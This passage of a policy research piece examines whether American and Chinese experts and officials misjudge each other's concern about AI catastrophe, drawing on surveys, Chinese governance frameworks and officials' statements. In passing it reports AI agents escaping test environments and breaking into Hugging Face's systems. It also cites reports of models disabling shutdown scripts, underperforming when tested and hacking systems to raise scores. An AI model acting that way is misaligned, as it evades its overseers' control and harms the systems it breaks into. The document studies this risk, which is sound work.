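The second row compares people who scored one standard deviation above and below the average on how isolationist they thought the public was in general. The scores came from one question on trade and one on America's role in the world, so the stereotype predicted errors about a war that neither question was about. NATO's support raised the public's approval of intervention by 19 points, but elites thought it would add only 4.

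The pull towards 50 percent can't account for an error of 43 points. Even if 90 percent of the public had favored intervention, the elites' average estimate would have been 47 percent, and a pull towards 50 wouldn't take an estimate past 50. The question's difficulty alone doesn't explain the error either, because members of the public also answered it, and their estimates of public support were about 15 points more accurate than the elites'.

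Neither the kind of government job the elites had held nor the news they followed consistently predicted their accuracy. The most educated respondents made the largest errors, possibly because they had heard more often that the public is isolationist. The elites could have looked up the answers to many of the questions in published polls.

Psychologists have proposed that people misjudge others by projecting their own views onto those who seem similar to them and by relying on stereotypes about those who seem different. If so, foreign policy elites stereotype ordinary voters because they see voters as unlike themselves.

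A foreign rival should seem at least as different, which is consistent with the weaker projection in American estimates of Chinese opinion. An American adviser who fears losing control of AI might assume that Beijing cares only about winning, while her Chinese counterpart might assume that Americans talk about safety only to hold China back. Each would then underestimate the other's concern, and being worried themselves would hardly reduce the error. Scientists might be an exception, because a computer scientist in Boston who has published alongside colleagues in Beijing for years may see them as similar to her and project her own view onto them.

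A stereotype could also raise estimates of Chinese concern. An American who thinks the Communist Party is obsessed with control may assume it must fear machines it can't control. She would then overestimate Chinese concern about a catastrophe, or mistake the Party's concern about political control for concern about a catastrophe. To find out which stereotype is affecting estimates, researchers need to measure it separately, as the Chicago Council surveys did. For instance, researchers could ask respondents how much Chinese officials care about several other dangers that all countries share.

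### When the other side is a rival

During the Cold War, the psychologist Scott Plous applied the idea of second-order beliefs to nuclear weapons. Game theorists usually described the arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each superpower is better off arming whatever the other does. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) argued that it was closer to a "perceptual dilemma," in which the two sides see different payoffs and neither sees the real ones. In his proposed model, each superpower most prefers that both disarm but believes the other most prefers to be the only one armed.

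The payoffs from the slowdown game show how little error this requires. Both countries' real payoffs are in the second column, but each believes its rival has those in the third.

| Outcome for a country | Its real payoff | What its rival thinks the payoff is |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races while the other slows | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while the other races | 0 | 0 |

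Each country is wrong about only one number, the 5 points it thinks its rival gets from racing alone. A rival with that payoff would race whatever happened, so each country expects the other to race and races too, to get 2 points instead of 0. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Each sees the other race, as it predicted, and has no reason to correct its mistake. An observer who saw only what the two countries did couldn't tell this from a real Prisoner's Dilemma. To find out, someone has to ask each side what it wants and what it thinks the other wants.

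Plous did this with a survey of the US Senate. For the other side, he used "surrogate Soviet political elites," who stood in for Soviet leaders, and he also reviewed public declarations by both governments. The Soviet half therefore has the two weaknesses described earlier: substitutes may answer differently from the people they represent, and governments have reasons to sound peaceful. The American half has a related problem, because a senator who says her country would prefer mutual disarmament is also flattering it. If both sides exaggerated their own goodwill, their suspicions of each other would look like misperceptions even where they were justified.

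Australians who later answered questions about the same arms race more often described it as a Prisoner's Dilemma. They included members of the federal parliament, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners, and many saw both superpowers as aggressive. Their answers are evidence of how the conflict looked from outside, but they can't establish what the superpowers wanted, because Australians could misjudge the superpowers just as the superpowers could misjudge each other.

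In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) experimentally compared two strategies: matching the other player's behavior from the start, and cooperating unconditionally for a period before matching. A cooperative opening could correct a false belief in a perceptual dilemma, but the other player could exploit it in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A government considering a short, unilateral pause in AI development would therefore need to know which dilemma it faced.

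Gestures may correct some people's beliefs better than others'. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, tested how Americans react to Chinese reassurance about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program to build ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 experts, including former policymakers, think tank researchers and academics. Respondents read that China's foreign minister had called worries about the program in Africa overstated, with one of three reasons or none, and then rated how threatening the program was on a scale from 0 to 6.

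| Reason given | Reported effect on perceived threat |
|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African debts | Down 0.50 among think tank researchers |
| Everyone gains, including the United States if it joins in | Down about 0.5 among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts |
| China is only doing what America does, so criticism is unfair | Up about 0.23 among policymakers and the public |

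None of the three reasons reassured the policymakers, who also rated the program 0.8 to 1.1 points more threatening than every other group did. East Asia experts saw it as less threatening than other experts did, and security experts saw it as more threatening.

Most of these effects are uncertain. Only 255 policymakers and 231 think tank researchers took part, so about 60 people in each group would have read each message. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error on a difference between two messages would be about half a point. The 0.23-point rise among policymakers is well within that margin, and the half-point drop among think tank researchers is about equal to it. With three messages and many subgroups, a few differences of this size could also appear by chance. The finding that policymakers were more alarmed than everyone else is more certain, because it uses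 the whole sample.

Lin and Ralston measured how threatened Americans felt, not what they thought Chinese officials believed, and had no Chinese answers for comparison. Their results still give researchers studying AI a reason not to treat "American experts" as one group. A survey of mainly academics and East Asia specialists, who are easier to reach, might find a small perception gap even if the president's advisers had a large one.

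The article also cites Jeffrey Friedman's finding that when national security officials said a statement had a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 58 percent of the time. Officials who give a range for the share of Chinese regulators worried about AI risk will therefore probably make it too narrow.

### What this makes plausible for AI

| Who estimated | What they estimated | Average error |
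|---|---|---|
| People in 11 countries | Compatriots' belief in human-caused climate change | −7.5 to −20.8 points |
| US public | Americans' expectation that the US would meet its climate goals | About −12 |
| US Mechanical Turk workers | Chinese people's belief in global warming | At least −18 |
| US foreign policy elites | Public support for intervention in Africa | −28 and −43 |

If most Chinese experts are seriously worried about an AI catastrophe, these results make it plausible that Americans underestimate the share by 10 to 40 percentage points. The lower half of that range seems more likely. Researchers tend to study subjects where they suspect a misperception, so published errors are probably larger than typical ones, and Carlson and Hill found smaller errors when they asked more careful questions. The same range could apply to Chinese estimates of American concern, for which there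 is less evidence.

The direction of the gap is less certain than it appears from the table, because nearly all of these errors concern views that most people held. Suppose an American believes that the share of worried Chinese regulators is 10 points lower than it is, and her answer is again pulled 30 percent of the way towards 50 percent. If the true share is 70 percent, she believes 60 and says 57, for a gap of −13. If the true share is 20 percent, she believes 10 and says 22, for a gap of +2. Predicting the sign of the gap therefore requires some idea of how common the concern is.

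Anyone can look up how many Chinese people accept that the world is warming, but almost nobody outside the Chinese government knows what its security officials think about losing control of AI. This secrecy should make individual estimates vary more than they do for climate change, even if it doesn't change their average. It could also lead people to rely on stereotypes, since little contradicts them, though American elites misjudged their own public despite having plenty of polls. A few intelligence officials may know more than any survey could tell them, but they are unlikely to answer a questionnaire.

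Commercial interests also differ between climate change and AI. Coal and oil companies had a reason to cast doubt on climate change, and Mildenberger and Tingley suggest that the companies' campaigns may have made acceptance of the science look rarer than it was. Some AI companies, by contrast, are themselves warning about the technology. A Chinese official could take such a warning as sincere, as an advertisement for how powerful the product is, or as an attempt to get rules that hurt competitors. He might assume that most American developers are worried if he thinks the warning is sincere, and that hardly any are if he doesn't. Climate research offers little guidance on which interpretation is more common.

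Finally, opinion about AI may change much faster than opinion about the climate. If the share of Chinese experts who call loss of control a top priority rises from 40 to 60 percent in a year, an American who relies on an accurate conversation from the start of that year will underestimate it by 20 points, even if she neither projects her own views nor relies on a stereotype. A nine-month delay between estimate and benchmark, as in the climate surveys, could by itself produce an error as large as most of those in the table.

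## What American and Chinese experts and officials say about the risk

The range of 10 to 40 points comes from other subjects. To check whether it applies to AI, researchers would need to know how worried each side really is, and the evidence for the two countries is very different. The United States has a 2026 survey of people who work on national security. China has an older survey of students, a series of official documents, and remarks that insiders have made to reporters.

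### American security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, of people with experience in fields such as defense, intelligence, diplomacy and AI policy. IST invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals, and people who had worked in the intelligence agencies and Congress.

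| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | The median was 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more, and most gave a lower figure |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said less than 1 percent |
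| How high a risk of catastrophe should society accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35 percent said less than 1 percent, 26 percent said 5 percent or more, and 24 percent were too unsure to say |

The first result looks far more alarming than the next two, but this may be because it includes cases in which AI operates outside human control without causing a catastrophe. A respondent who put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 33 percent and the chance of the catastrophe at 3 percent would have to think that at least nine in ten such cases would not kill 10 million people by 2050. She may be picturing a limited escape, like the one OpenAI disclosed on July 21, six days after the survey closed. In that incident, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

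The published wording doesn't specify how long the AI must stay outside human control, or whether people could stop it. Answers clustered near both ends of the scale. Some respondents may have imagined a brief escape and others a permanent one, or they may simply disagree. Either way, the 33 percent is not an estimate of the chance that people irreversibly lose control. The question about 10 million deaths is a better benchmark because it specifies an outcome and a date.

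IST also highlights that 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both, so the 61 percent is about 34 people, or 31 percent of everyone who completed the survey. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates could be slightly below their limits. About 25 experienced people still think their country is running a larger risk than it should, which is striking, but they are not a majority of the sample.

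IST found its respondents through professional networks and referrals, and 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. It ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. People who fear AI may have been more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the survey, even though everyone who finished was offered $150. If those who put the probability of the catastrophe at 10 percent or more were twice as likely as others to respond, they would make up 15 percent of the 350 people invited, compared with 26 percent of respondents.

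The results also combine serving officials with former ones, so they are an imperfect benchmark for the views of either group.

IST asked more than 70 questions, but its findings and appendices include no estimate of how worried Chinese officials are. In the closest result, 54 percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected AI to reduce that risk. A respondent could expect escalation whether or not she thinks Chinese officials are worried about AI. With one more question, IST could have collected estimates of Chinese concern from about a hundred people who have advised or worked for the American government.

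Respondents to the IST survey were more cautious than some American officials have been in public statements. Asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 32 percent favored safety, 29 percent favored speed and 38 percent wanted a balance. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." President Trump said in September that safety guardrails for AI were unnecessary, although he had earlier said he discussed them with Xi, according to a Financial Times article that Al Bayan published in Arabic (Olcott, Leahy and colleagues, 2026). A Chinese analyst who relied on these official statements would judge American concern to be much lower than one who read the survey.

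### Chinese students in 2024

The nearest Chinese equivalent is a survey of students who may one day hold such jobs. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. They recruited participants through each university's "Treehole," an online platform only current students can use, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan each.

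When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put AI that pursues the wrong goals last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Seventeen percent agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 64 percent disagreed. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm.

When asked which of AI's own risks concerned them most, however, the students chose existential risk first more often than anything except surveillance and loss of privacy. This is compatible with the previous ranking, since a student can think nuclear war is more likely than AI to end humanity and still consider extinction the worst thing AI might do. Whether an American would be right to guess that these students "hardly worry about extinction" therefore depends on which question is used to check the guess.

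American adults also ranked AI last among causes of extinction in a similar survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, so the students' results don't show that they were less worried than Americans. Some other comparisons suggest the students were less worried, and others suggest they were more worried.

| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems | 35% | 51% in one survey, 58 to 61% in another |
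| Worry little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily life | 49% | 72% |

Americans seemed more cautious about developing AI, but the students, who attended two elite universities, were more worried about its effects on their own lives. These comparisons are imperfect because the Americans were ordinary adults of all ages, and the surveys worded the question about a pause differently.

The students may also have been guarded in their answers. Corvino and Li promised anonymity but collected each student's WeChat ID to pay them. The researchers were most concerned about the answers to two political questions. On these, 85 percent of students wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61 percent disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both majority views match government policy. Students had less reason to hide their opinions about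 extinction.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. The students answered before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and more than two years before AI agents from both countries broke out of test environments. No newer survey appears to have asked Chinese AI experts or officials how likely they think a catastrophe is, and the 2024 London survey of AI researchers didn't ask for a probability. Researchers have to use documents and interviews for more recent evidence.

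### What Chinese official bodies have written

The most detailed documents are three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China.

| Version | What it contains about loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | A possible future in which AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control |
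| 2.0 (September 2025) | A sudden "leap" in intelligence that could lead to this, a principle of preventing loss of control, and emergency measures such as circuit breakers |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | AI that has begun to improve itself, and reports of models that deceive testers, resist being shut down or break out of tests |

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a real change in emphasis. Version 2.0 covered terrorists' use of AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material about such weapons out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a law professor who wrote an official explanation of the document, considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important additions. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports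 that another expert commentary, on the regulator's website, linked the new principle to risks that threaten human survival.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) presents the danger as no longer only hypothetical. The committee cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled their shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke into real systems to improve their scores. It writes that people should watch whether AI's speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it, and calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks.

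TC260 nevertheless lists loss of control as one risk among many, including biased training data, damage to ordinary computer networks, and the use of export controls by "certain countries" to cut off supplies of chips and software. It calls innovation in AI the first priority. A coder who counted every risk in the document as evidence of *anquan* concern would record a lot of concern, some of it about American trade policy.

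The framework's intended audience gives some reason to take it seriously. Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and companies, because TC260 released it at an annual domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China presented a different AI initiative. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that version 3.0 came out at the same event on September 14. That was ten days before a meeting between Trump and Xi, but TC260 had also released versions in the two previous Septembers, so the date is weak evidence that TC260 was sending a message to Washington.

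The framework doesn't bind companies, but it can lead to binding rules. Four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, which cover the labeling of AI-generated content, took effect within the next nine months. Labeling fits the government's long-standing interest in controlling information, so the fact that it became a requirement quickly doesn't mean that protections against loss of control will follow as fast.

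The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank under the industry ministry, has been more explicit about how much priority the danger deserves. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Chinese organization Concordia AI, CAICT's November 2025 report graded risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology that would cause it.

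| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that becomes self-aware or escapes human control | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |
| Chatbots that leak data in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |

CAICT thus judged an AI catastrophe far more severe than chatbots leaking information, but gave it a lower priority. It also wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation in case the danger grew. An American who estimated that CAICT's experts consider loss of control extremely serious would be right only if "serious" meant severe rather than urgent. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which includes a translation of the report, calls it the "AI Safety/Security Research Report," keeping both meanings of *anquan*, safety and security.

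The ranking may already be out of date. AI Safety in China reports that in February 2026 CAICT added risks from the most advanced models to its safety benchmark, and that TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. CAICT could still hold the same ranking despite both steps, since it had already recommended preparing for loss of control.

The warning from the Ministry of State Security is the hardest to interpret. In an essay of September 13, 2026, the minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The essay also covered threats to the political regime. According to The Straits Times, his examples were Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Olcott and colleagues describe the warning as one of the most comprehensive yet from a senior Chinese authority, with dangers ranging from cyberattacks and data theft to political instability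 and military conflict.

Those dangers come mainly from people who use AI against China, and fear of these dangers can have the opposite effect on policy from fear of losing control. If Chen worries that American models will be used to break into Chinese power stations, he has a reason to want better Chinese models quickly. But he has a reason to want both countries to slow down if he worries that any sufficiently advanced model could escape.

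Chen may also have been thinking of the coming summit. A person close to Chinese regulators told Olcott and colleagues that the statement was a signal to the United States that there was room to talk about AI. Chen could still have been sincere, since a minister worried about AI would also have reason to seek talks.

### Scientists and companies

Chinese scientists who fear a catastrophe have gained a more formal role since February 2025, when they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) interviewed dozens of people about CnAISDA for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They describe it as a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, that represents China abroad and advises the government.

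Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the government adviser Lan Xue, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues think several of its experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe. They trace the group's origins to a few scientists who raised the subject in the late 2010s, before any government had an AI safety institute, so the scientists were not simply copying a foreign institution to get China into international discussions. That argument doesn't apply to the officials who later supported them. Singer and colleagues think those officials mostly wanted China to take part in such discussions.

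The association had little power of its own in its first year. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that it had no dedicated staff, separate budget or Chinese-language website. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself, although some of its members did. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, worked with Concordia AI to test Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities such as strategic deception, using software from the British institute.

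Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China* on July 14, and it regularly tests leading models for dangerous capabilities. In May, according to AI Safety in China, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Such tests don't measure what developers believe about the risk. Developers may have neglected loss of control because they aren't worried about it, or worked hard on it and failed.

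Concordia AI's newsletter covers discouraging signs, including CAICT's low ranking, as well as encouraging ones, even though one might expect a group that promotes AI safety to stress the good news. That makes it a better guide than a collection of promising quotations like MIRI's, but it still doesn't show what percentage of Chinese experts are worried.

Chinese AI companies seem to pay little attention to the subject. Executives and investors at leading Chinese AI groups told Olcott and colleagues that their organizations had no serious discussions of catastrophic or existential risk. One investor in two language model developers said safety hardly ever came up at investor meetings. The investor had recently noticed some discussion among researchers and at social gatherings, but nothing like the debate in the United States.

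One executive said that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot want to build artificial general intelligence but generally assume that an American company will do so first. In his view, the first company would then have to answer the ethical questions, while Chinese companies concentrate on catching up and making money. If he is right, Chinese executives might readily agree that such a system could escape control and still leave the problem to the Americans.

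These remarks describe what people discuss at work, and a researcher who is frightened of AI may not mention it in a meeting about sales. The sources were also few, mostly unnamed, and chosen by reporters. But they had less reason than a government spokesperson to please a foreign audience, and admitting that their own company ignores a danger reflects badly on it. Their account is therefore fairly persuasive about the companies they know, though it can't show how common this attitude is among Chinese AI researchers.

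### Why the two sides cannot be subtracted

| Evidence | Whose view | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST survey, April to July 2026 | 111 American security practitioners | Probability estimates given in confidence | 26% put a catastrophe at 10 percent or more |
| Student survey, April 2024 | 1,028 students at two Chinese universities | Agreement with statements, and rankings | 17% agreed that AI could threaten humanity |
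| CAICT report, November 2025 | A think tank under a Chinese ministry | Priority for government action | Loss of control ranked medium to low |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | A Chinese standards committee and the experts it consulted | Published guidance | Loss of control included, innovation put first |
| State security essay, September 2026 | One Chinese minister | A public warning | Emphasis on cyberattacks, instability and conflict |
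| Remarks to reporters, September 2026 | A few Chinese executives and investors | Discussion within companies | Hardly any serious talk of catastrophe |

Only the surveys provide percentages, and someone determined to calculate the actual difference from them could get almost any answer.

| American figure | Chinese figure | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|
| 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 percent or more | 17% of students agreed that AI could threaten humanity | +70 points |
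| 26% put the chance of 10 million deaths at 10 percent or more | The same 17% | +9 points |
| 32% favored safety over speed | 35% of students supported a six-month pause | −3 points |

None of the three rows supports a sound conclusion about which side is more worried. Americans appear vastly more worried in the first row, slightly more worried in the second, and about as worried as the Chinese in the third. But the American respondents who had served in government had a median of ten years there, while the Chinese respondents were still at university. Weighting can't correct for this difference, because the student sample contained no officials. The questions also differed. The American question about deaths specified a number and a deadline, while the Chinese question about humanity specified neither. The two surveys were also two years apart, at a time when AI was changing quickly.

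The same problem affects measurements of a perception gap. Suppose an American official estimates that 30 percent of Chinese regulators put the chance of 10 million deaths at 10 percent or more. The 13-point difference between her estimate and the students' 17 percent wouldn't measure her error, because the students weren't regulators and didn't answer that question. The real share could be 10 percent or 50. CAICT's ranking can't be used to check her estimate either, because "medium to low" isn't a percentage and a think tank's report may not match what its staff believe.

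The Pentagon put speed ahead of the risks of imperfect alignment, while TC260 put innovation first but described the danger at length. This suggests that Americans should be wary of treating Beijing's enthusiasm for AI as proof that it is less worried than Washington. The comparison between these documents is rough, though, because a defense ministry and a standards committee have different jobs, and China's military may take a different view from TC260.

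### How far Chinese concern goes

One reason to think Chinese concern is real is that some Chinese scientists warned of catastrophe in the 2010s, before there was much to gain from doing so. Several of them now advise the government or lead major laboratories. Participants in the unofficial talks of summer 2026 told Olcott and colleagues that both sides feared extremely powerful systems escaping control. People who attend such talks are unusually interested in cooperation, but reports from the meetings at least suggest that Chinese experts discuss the danger in private as well as in public.

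Some specialists outside computer science are also concerned. AI Safety in China describes an essay by Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wants the central government to have the power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival. Using this power would cost Chinese companies a great deal, so the proposal is harder to dismiss as a gesture towards foreigners than a call for cooperation would be.

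In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators also published guidelines for AI agents that listed "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. If regulators enforce the guidelines, that is better evidence of worry than a speech, but they might want such controls just to stop agents from deleting files. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a Chinese standards report on agents that dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools.

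The argument that the concern is marginal relies on how institutions use their money and authority. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments, but DeepSeek was absent when CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version in July 2025. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed similar international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. Compliance was also patchy among companies outside China, so this is better evidence that voluntary commitments are weak than that Chinese companies are unusually careless.

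The government's other goals also compete with safety. A person familiar with the thinking of Chinese regulators told Olcott and colleagues that strict oversight would not serve the national interest while China was still catching up. Sheehan and Singer similarly judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, in both words and actions. The main reason for its binding rules had been to control political content.

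Experts may also have less influence than their titles suggest. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that much of the academic debate in China seems to have little effect on policy. In November 2025, Yi Zeng and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led about 40 experts in writing a report on threats to human survival for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organizes. Official accounts of the conference's opening and main sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. This seems to conflict with Sheehan's view that scientists influence policy more in China than in the United States, though both could be true if scientists have little influence in either country.

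Much of the evidence that concern is marginal dates from 2025, before the escapes of summer 2026 and the latest framework. But the executives' remarks are from September 2026, so companies may have been slower than the government to pay attention. By October, AI Safety in China was reporting that ByteDance had set up a new safety department, though the department could just as easily handle fraud or political content as loss of control.

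Some Chinese officials may be both worried and confident. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the prevailing view among policymakers, which is that AI is a powerful technology that people can govern. An official who holds this view might call an escape catastrophic and fund tests and emergency controls, but still put its probability at 1 percent because he expects these measures to work. His probability estimate alone would make him seem less concerned about the risk than his spending does.

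The evidence suggests that in China a group of well-connected scientists is seriously worried, regulators are paying growing attention, and many companies give the danger little thought. It doesn't show what share of each group is worried. An American would probably be wrong to conclude from meeting Yao at a conference that Chinese laboratories share his fears, or from talking to an investor in Beijing that nobody in the government is worried.

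## What each side believes about the other

The simplest way to find out whether Americans draw such conclusions from a conference or a meeting with an investor is to ask them about their second-order beliefs. No published study seems to have done so. Eight searches in English, four of a large preprint archive and four of the wider web, found no survey, expert panel or interview study in which AI experts or officials in one country estimated how much their counterparts in another worried about catastrophe. The search terms included "second-order beliefs," "perception gap" and "misperception," always with wording about the United States and China, so the searches could have missed a study in Chinese or one about another pair of countries, such as India and Pakistan.

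The nearest result was *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study that asked AI researchers whether AI might soon improve itself at an explosive rate. Interviewees who knew Chinese research communities described widespread skepticism there. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, didn't think this was possible, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money." But the professor was judging compatriots rather than foreign counterparts, and someone who dismisses an intelligence explosion may still fear other AI risks, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus. The paper calls its international comparisons speculative.

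Other studies asked related questions but did not measure what people believe about their foreign counterparts' views. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about their own concerns, and 21.6 percent put dangerous AI capabilities among the three areas that worried them most. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI, which people can answer without any idea of how worried the Chinese government is about AI.

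*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study with 42 participants, collected estimates of the chance that the two countries would at some point both pause AI development. The estimate was 13 percent without a scenario about an AI-driven conflict and 19 percent with one, but with so few participants the difference could easily be due to chance. These estimates also depend only partly on how worried the participants think each government is.

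The remaining evidence comes from remarks people made in public for other reasons. It includes experts' own remarks, officials' statements, and journalists' summaries. The summaries are the weakest evidence, because a phrase like "Chinese commentators" could refer to three people or three hundred.

### American views of Beijing

Treasury Secretary Bessent, who negotiates with China on AI, has touched on Beijing's thinking in several official statements. In May he said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. In a speech on November 10, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he presented a new dialogue as a guard against shared risks, but added that "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. Calling the risks shared is not an estimate of Chinese concern, because a country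 can face a risk without being afraid of it.

Ten days later Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xi might have agreed because he fears that a malfunction will start a war, or because he wants the Party to keep sole command of the army.

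Trump's own account is no clearer. He said that he and Xi shared a strong interest in superintelligence but didn't define the term, according to a journalist's summary in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A strong interest could mean concern about the risks or a desire to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

Among laboratory leaders, Amodei wrote in his September essay calling for a slowdown that "global pacing will require cooperation with China," according to ABC News, so he presumably thinks Beijing might cooperate. But he also wanted Washington to keep its chip restrictions and to limit any slowdown so that American companies kept their lead. The passages quoted in the press don't show whether he thinks Beijing is unworried or thinks it is frightened but would break its word, since he could want these conditions in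 either case.

Some former American officials want talks with China partly because they believe a dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They presumably think Washington knows too little now, which is a reason to expect American estimates of Chinese concern to vary widely.

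Specialists on China have been more direct. In 2025, Carnegie Endowment analysts wrote that motivation within China to address catastrophic risks, "as elsewhere, might be limited." They gave a low estimate of Chinese concern, but by adding "as elsewhere" they avoided claiming that China worries less than America does. MIRI wrote in July 2026 that China had "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" on AI governance since at least 2017. The two judgments don't strictly conflict, because they were made a year apart and a country can be willing to engage without being afraid. Still, an official who had read only the first would probably give a lower estimate of Chinese concern than one who had read only the second.

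American politicians also hear from Chinese experts directly. On April 29, 2026, according to China-US Focus, Senator Bernie Sanders invited the government adviser Xue Lan and the scientist Yi Zeng to join two American colleagues in a discussion on Capitol Hill about runaway AI. They appeared by video. A politician who watched would have learned that some prominent Chinese experts take the danger seriously, but might also have overestimated how many do, since organizers of such an event tend to invite people who want to talk about the danger.

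### Chinese views of Washington

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has come close to estimating American concern. In Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, she wrote in early September that both governments "increasingly recognize AI safety and security as a strategic issue." As evidence for the American side, she cited an executive order and a presidential memorandum from June. She also described growing mistrust, so she evidently doesn't treat distrust of Washington as a reason to think it is unworried about AI safety.

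However, her estimate may not be about catastrophe. She describes the June documents as dealing mainly with cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. An American official could be very concerned about all of these and still think that AI will never escape human control. As with *anquan*, someone can be right that the other side is worried about "safety and security" but wrong about which dangers it has in mind.

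Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a lower estimate. Xin told the state-run Global Times on September 14 that the effort to contain China was taking up more of Washington's attention, while safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside." Of the five meanings of seriousness, this remark is about rank among priorities. Xin attributed the neglect to fear that China would catch up, so Xin may believe that Americans see the danger but are putting the rivalry with China first.

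Recent statements by US leaders supported Xin's view. Chen (2026) notes in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that a day earlier Trump had likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" whose scenarios wouldn't happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress wouldn't lead on regulating AI safety, although he acknowledged the need for guardrails to stop AI from running out of control.

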